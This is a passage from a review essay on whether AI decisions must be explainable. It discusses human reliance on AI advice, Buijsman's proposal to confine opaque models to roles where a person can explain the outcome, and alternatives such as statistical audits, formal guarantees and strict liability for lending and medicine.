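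John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) object that critics of AI ask it for more than people can supply. In Robinson's summary, they hold that bias and motivated reasoning make human decisions at least as inscrutable as those of AI. If society lets doctors and judges decide without inspecting their brains, it seems inconsistent to reject a model because nobody can follow its calculations. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, notes that explanations of deep networks tend to sacrifice completeness to be easy to understand, and the same could be said of nearly every reason a person gives.

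Buijsman replies that human explanations are useful even when imperfect. Other people can judge whether the stated reasons support the decision, and the practice of giving reasons probably survived because it improves decisions. This is plausible, though a practice's age is weak evidence that it works.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than human decision-makers. At least two differences between people and machines could support this view. The first is that people can roughly predict other people's mistakes but are much worse at predicting a machine's. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's self-driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway, an error that a driving examiner would never think to test a human for. The second difference is scale, since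 a biased model can lead to unfair treatment of everyone who applies to a bank, not just the applicants a single prejudiced clerk would handle.

Neither difference shows that a machine must explain more of its decisions than a person would, since either could equally justify stricter testing instead. A higher standard can also hurt applicants if regulators ban a model for failing a test on which the clerks would do even worse.

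Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, an AI system should have to be able to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to. A company then can't escape the duty to explain by handing the decision to software, and it doesn't have to pay for explanations that nobody would demand from a human. They leave open a different standard later, as the abilities of AI systems change. This is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't cover decisions that only machines make, such as scoring every customer every night, because there is no human practice to copy.

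### Why an accurate system may not improve decisions

Most defenders of explanation argue that something besides good outcomes matters. Buijsman's 2026 paper is unusual because it accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He then argues as follows:

1. In high-stakes work, a person usually decides what to do with an AI system's output.
2. People often reject its good advice and accept its bad advice, so a more accurate system doesn't reliably lead to better decisions.
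3. Without reasons, it is also harder to correct mistakes afterwards.
4. Explanations can help with both problems.
5. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want explanations.

#### The evidence about advice

In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive and were paid extra for each correct answer. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI that was 86% accurate. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it. When the AI's advice differed from their answer, they kept their own 72% of the time.

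Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation. There were only two possible answers, so the cases where the AI was right and the person wrong must have outnumbered the opposite cases by 86 − 55.5 = 30.5 percentage points. If people had changed 28% of their contested answers without regard to who was right, their accuracy would have risen to

$$0.555 + 0.28 \times 0.305 \approx 0.64$$

Ignoring good advice can keep accuracy from rising but can't lower it. A drop in accuracy therefore means that either people gave up right answers much more readily than wrong ones, or the percentages don't all describe the same people and reviews. This makes the experiment better evidence that people ignore good advice than that the advice made them less accurate.

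Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with an AI's help. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. The recruiters with the more accurate AI also spent less time on the task and clicked less, apparently because they trusted it to do the work. Experienced recruiters did better than others with the less accurate AI and worse with the more accurate one, perhaps because they were more inclined to think for themselves.

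In a third study, of 758 consultants, the effect of using GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, depended on the task. Consultants who used it did 40% better at product innovation than those without it, but 23% worse at solving business problems, where the model missed relevant context. A short training session made the business results worse. Users who had the training did 29% worse than unaided consultants, compared with 16% worse for users without it. Current models would miss less, but Dell'Acqua's result suggests that people may check a better model less carefully, so some of the gain could disappear.

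#### Whether explanations would help

None of these three results shows that explanations would solve the problem. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did better with a less accurate system, but that doesn't mean employers should buy less accurate software. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanations, such as scores for the importance of each feature, have done little to improve decisions in experiments. But he argues that participants never really understood the system, because the explanations didn't make them better at predicting what it would do. On his reading, the experiments reveal little about good explanations because they tested bad ones.

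This could make his claim impossible to refute, since one could dismiss any explanation that fails as not a real explanation. He avoids that problem by naming a separate test of understanding. He would be wrong if researchers found explanations that helped people predict a system but didn't improve their decisions.

His evidence that explanations can help includes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Those who saw only its answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and they kept relying on it after its answers got worse. He also cites the maze experiment and others in which an explanation made an answer easier to check. But a route drawn through a maze needn't show how the AI found it, so this report classes it as a justification. The argument from outcomes therefore supports giving people something they can check, which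 only sometimes needs to be a faithful explanation.

#### Correcting mistakes

The argument that people need explanations to correct mistakes depends on what went wrong. An applicant can dispute a false figure if she knows what data the bank used. If the data are right and the bank drew the wrong conclusion from them, Buijsman thinks she needs to know its reasoning. One proposal would let her suggest a different rule and have the bank test it against its own. Buijsman objects that nobody knows exactly what rule an opaque model follows, so it would be hard to say how the new rule differs or why it is better.

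Buijsman's case for explanations is weaker for engineers. They didn't need an explanation tool to see why Tesla's software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, since the moon is round and roughly the right color. Subtler faults are harder to diagnose, and Buijsman hopes that explanations will lead to more precise repairs, but he admits that this may be partly wishful thinking. Even when engineers know the cause, they often can't do much except retrain the model on different data. Methods that isolate the parts of a network responsible for a behavior let engineers change those parts directly, though not always with the intended result.

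He also accepts that an argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system if it leads to better results even after counting all the misplaced trust and uncorrected mistakes.

### Using opaque AI where a person can still explain the decision

Buijsman proposes that hospitals and banks limit how they use opaque AI rather than stop using it. Under his proposal, they would avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, and give AI a role that leaves a person able to explain the decision without referring to the AI. Blackman reaches a similar position in a review of the medical debate, finding a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

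- *Sepsis.* Instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis, the system suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them. The doctor then explains her diagnosis by the test results.
- *Breast cancer screening.* One radiologist and one AI system examine each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists. If either suspects cancer, the patient has further tests.
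- *Health insurance.* The system pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines the others without its help, so a person can explain every rejection.

The proposal is attractive because it provides explanations where people most need them. When an insurer pays a claim, the claimant rarely wants to know why. But in all three cases, the AI still influences decisions in ways the human explanation leaves out.

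The doctor can explain her diagnosis by citing the tests she ran, but the system influenced which tests she chose. If it never suggests the test for a patient's rare disease, her explanation will be honest and, as far as she knows, complete, but it will be wrong. In the screening example, a woman with a missed cancer may want to know why nobody called her back. The radiologist can explain only her own judgment, but the hospital also relied on the fact that the AI had not flagged a problem.

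The insurance employee doesn't see the score, but she knows that every claim on her desk fell below the threshold, so she may look harder for reasons to reject them. The insurer could test this by secretly sending her some claims that the system would have paid and checking whether she rejects more of them than a colleague who sees a random mix of claims.

The arrangement can also lead to more mistakes when applied to loans. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and its model approves 6,000 of them. A clerk decides the other 4,000 alone. If she is right on 70% of these and the model would have been right on 80%, the bank makes 400 more mistakes to have a human reason for every refusal. (These numbers are invented, and she might do better than the model on difficult cases.) Someone who thinks only outcomes matter would have to object. Vredenburgh could accept the extra mistakes, provided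 that the clerk's reasons are her real ones.

Many banks needn't face the dilemma. Buijsman writes that nobody can yet properly explain AI systems, which is reasonable to say of deep networks but not of a scorecard. His proposal is most useful where people have looked for a good model that they can understand and failed to find one.

### Other ways to hold a system accountable

Explanation is one of several ways to find out whether a system works properly and to make someone answer for it when it doesn't. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare it with statistical evidence and with theoretical guarantees, and they discuss strict liability separately. Each is good for different cases:

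| Means | Where it works | Where it fails | What it could do about loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The goal is hard to define, or the data may be wrong | Nobody recorded the relevant factor, or the best solution is too complex to explain | Reveal that the bank counted a payment the applicant didn't miss |
| Statistical evidence | People can measure the results and can afford to wait for them | Someone needs to know about a single decision | Reveal that the bank refuses more women than comparable men |
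| Formal guarantee | People can state both the problem and the solution exactly | Most real situations | Prove that a higher income never lowers a score |
| Strict liability | The injury is plain and money can make up for it | Nobody can tell who suffered a wrong | Very little |

Statistical evidence suits an automatic landing system, which regulators can compare with human pilots by counting accidents. The rarer the failures, the more landings this takes. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million landings, a regulator needs about three million landings without a failure. Collecting this evidence also means letting some of the harm happen first, unless a simulation is good enough to replace real flights.

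In some fields, American law already uses statistics to decide when someone has to explain a decision. Doshi-Velez and her coauthors note that a person alleging discrimination usually has to produce some evidence that it was intentional. In jury selection, employment and housing, however, the decision-maker can be required to explain once someone shows that the results exclude a disproportionate number of people of one race or gender. This is a promising model for AI because no applicant has to suspect a problem first. A regulator could examine a bank's results every year and demand an explanation for any that look wrong.

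People trust encryption because mathematicians have proved some of its properties, and nobody asks for an explanation of each encrypted message. Similar proofs are possible for simple credit models. For example, a scorecard that adds 0.5 points for every $10,000 of income can't lower anyone's score for earning more. But nobody can prove that the scorecard is fair until people agree on an exact definition of fairness.

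Strict liability spares crash victims the need for an explanation, and it can also settle cases in which several parties blame each other. Yoon and colleagues describe a lawsuit over a young woman who died after software recommended, and her doctor prescribed, two weight-loss drugs she should not have received. A court ruled for both the doctor and the software company, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. If the company had been strictly liable, her family wouldn't have had to show how the software reached its recommendation.

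Yoon and colleagues argue that explanations affect blame too. A doctor who sends a patient home because a model mistook COVID-19 for a cold bears more of the blame if she could see that the model's reasoning made no sense than if she couldn't see its reasoning at all. That gives doctors a reason to prefer opaque systems, and so does the effort of reading explanations. A hospital that wants its doctors to check a system's reasoning can't leave the choice of system entirely to them.

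Strict liability is of little use for refused loans. A refusal may be correct, so the applicant would first have to show that the bank wronged her, which usually requires an explanation or someone who can test the model. Making banks pay every applicant they refuse would encourage them to lend to people who can't repay.

A law could also require only some decisions to be explainable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require this in a set proportion of cases or in certain kinds of case, which would leave the system free to use more complex reasoning for the few that need it. For a bank, the obvious rule would be to require the model to be explainable only when it refuses an applicant.
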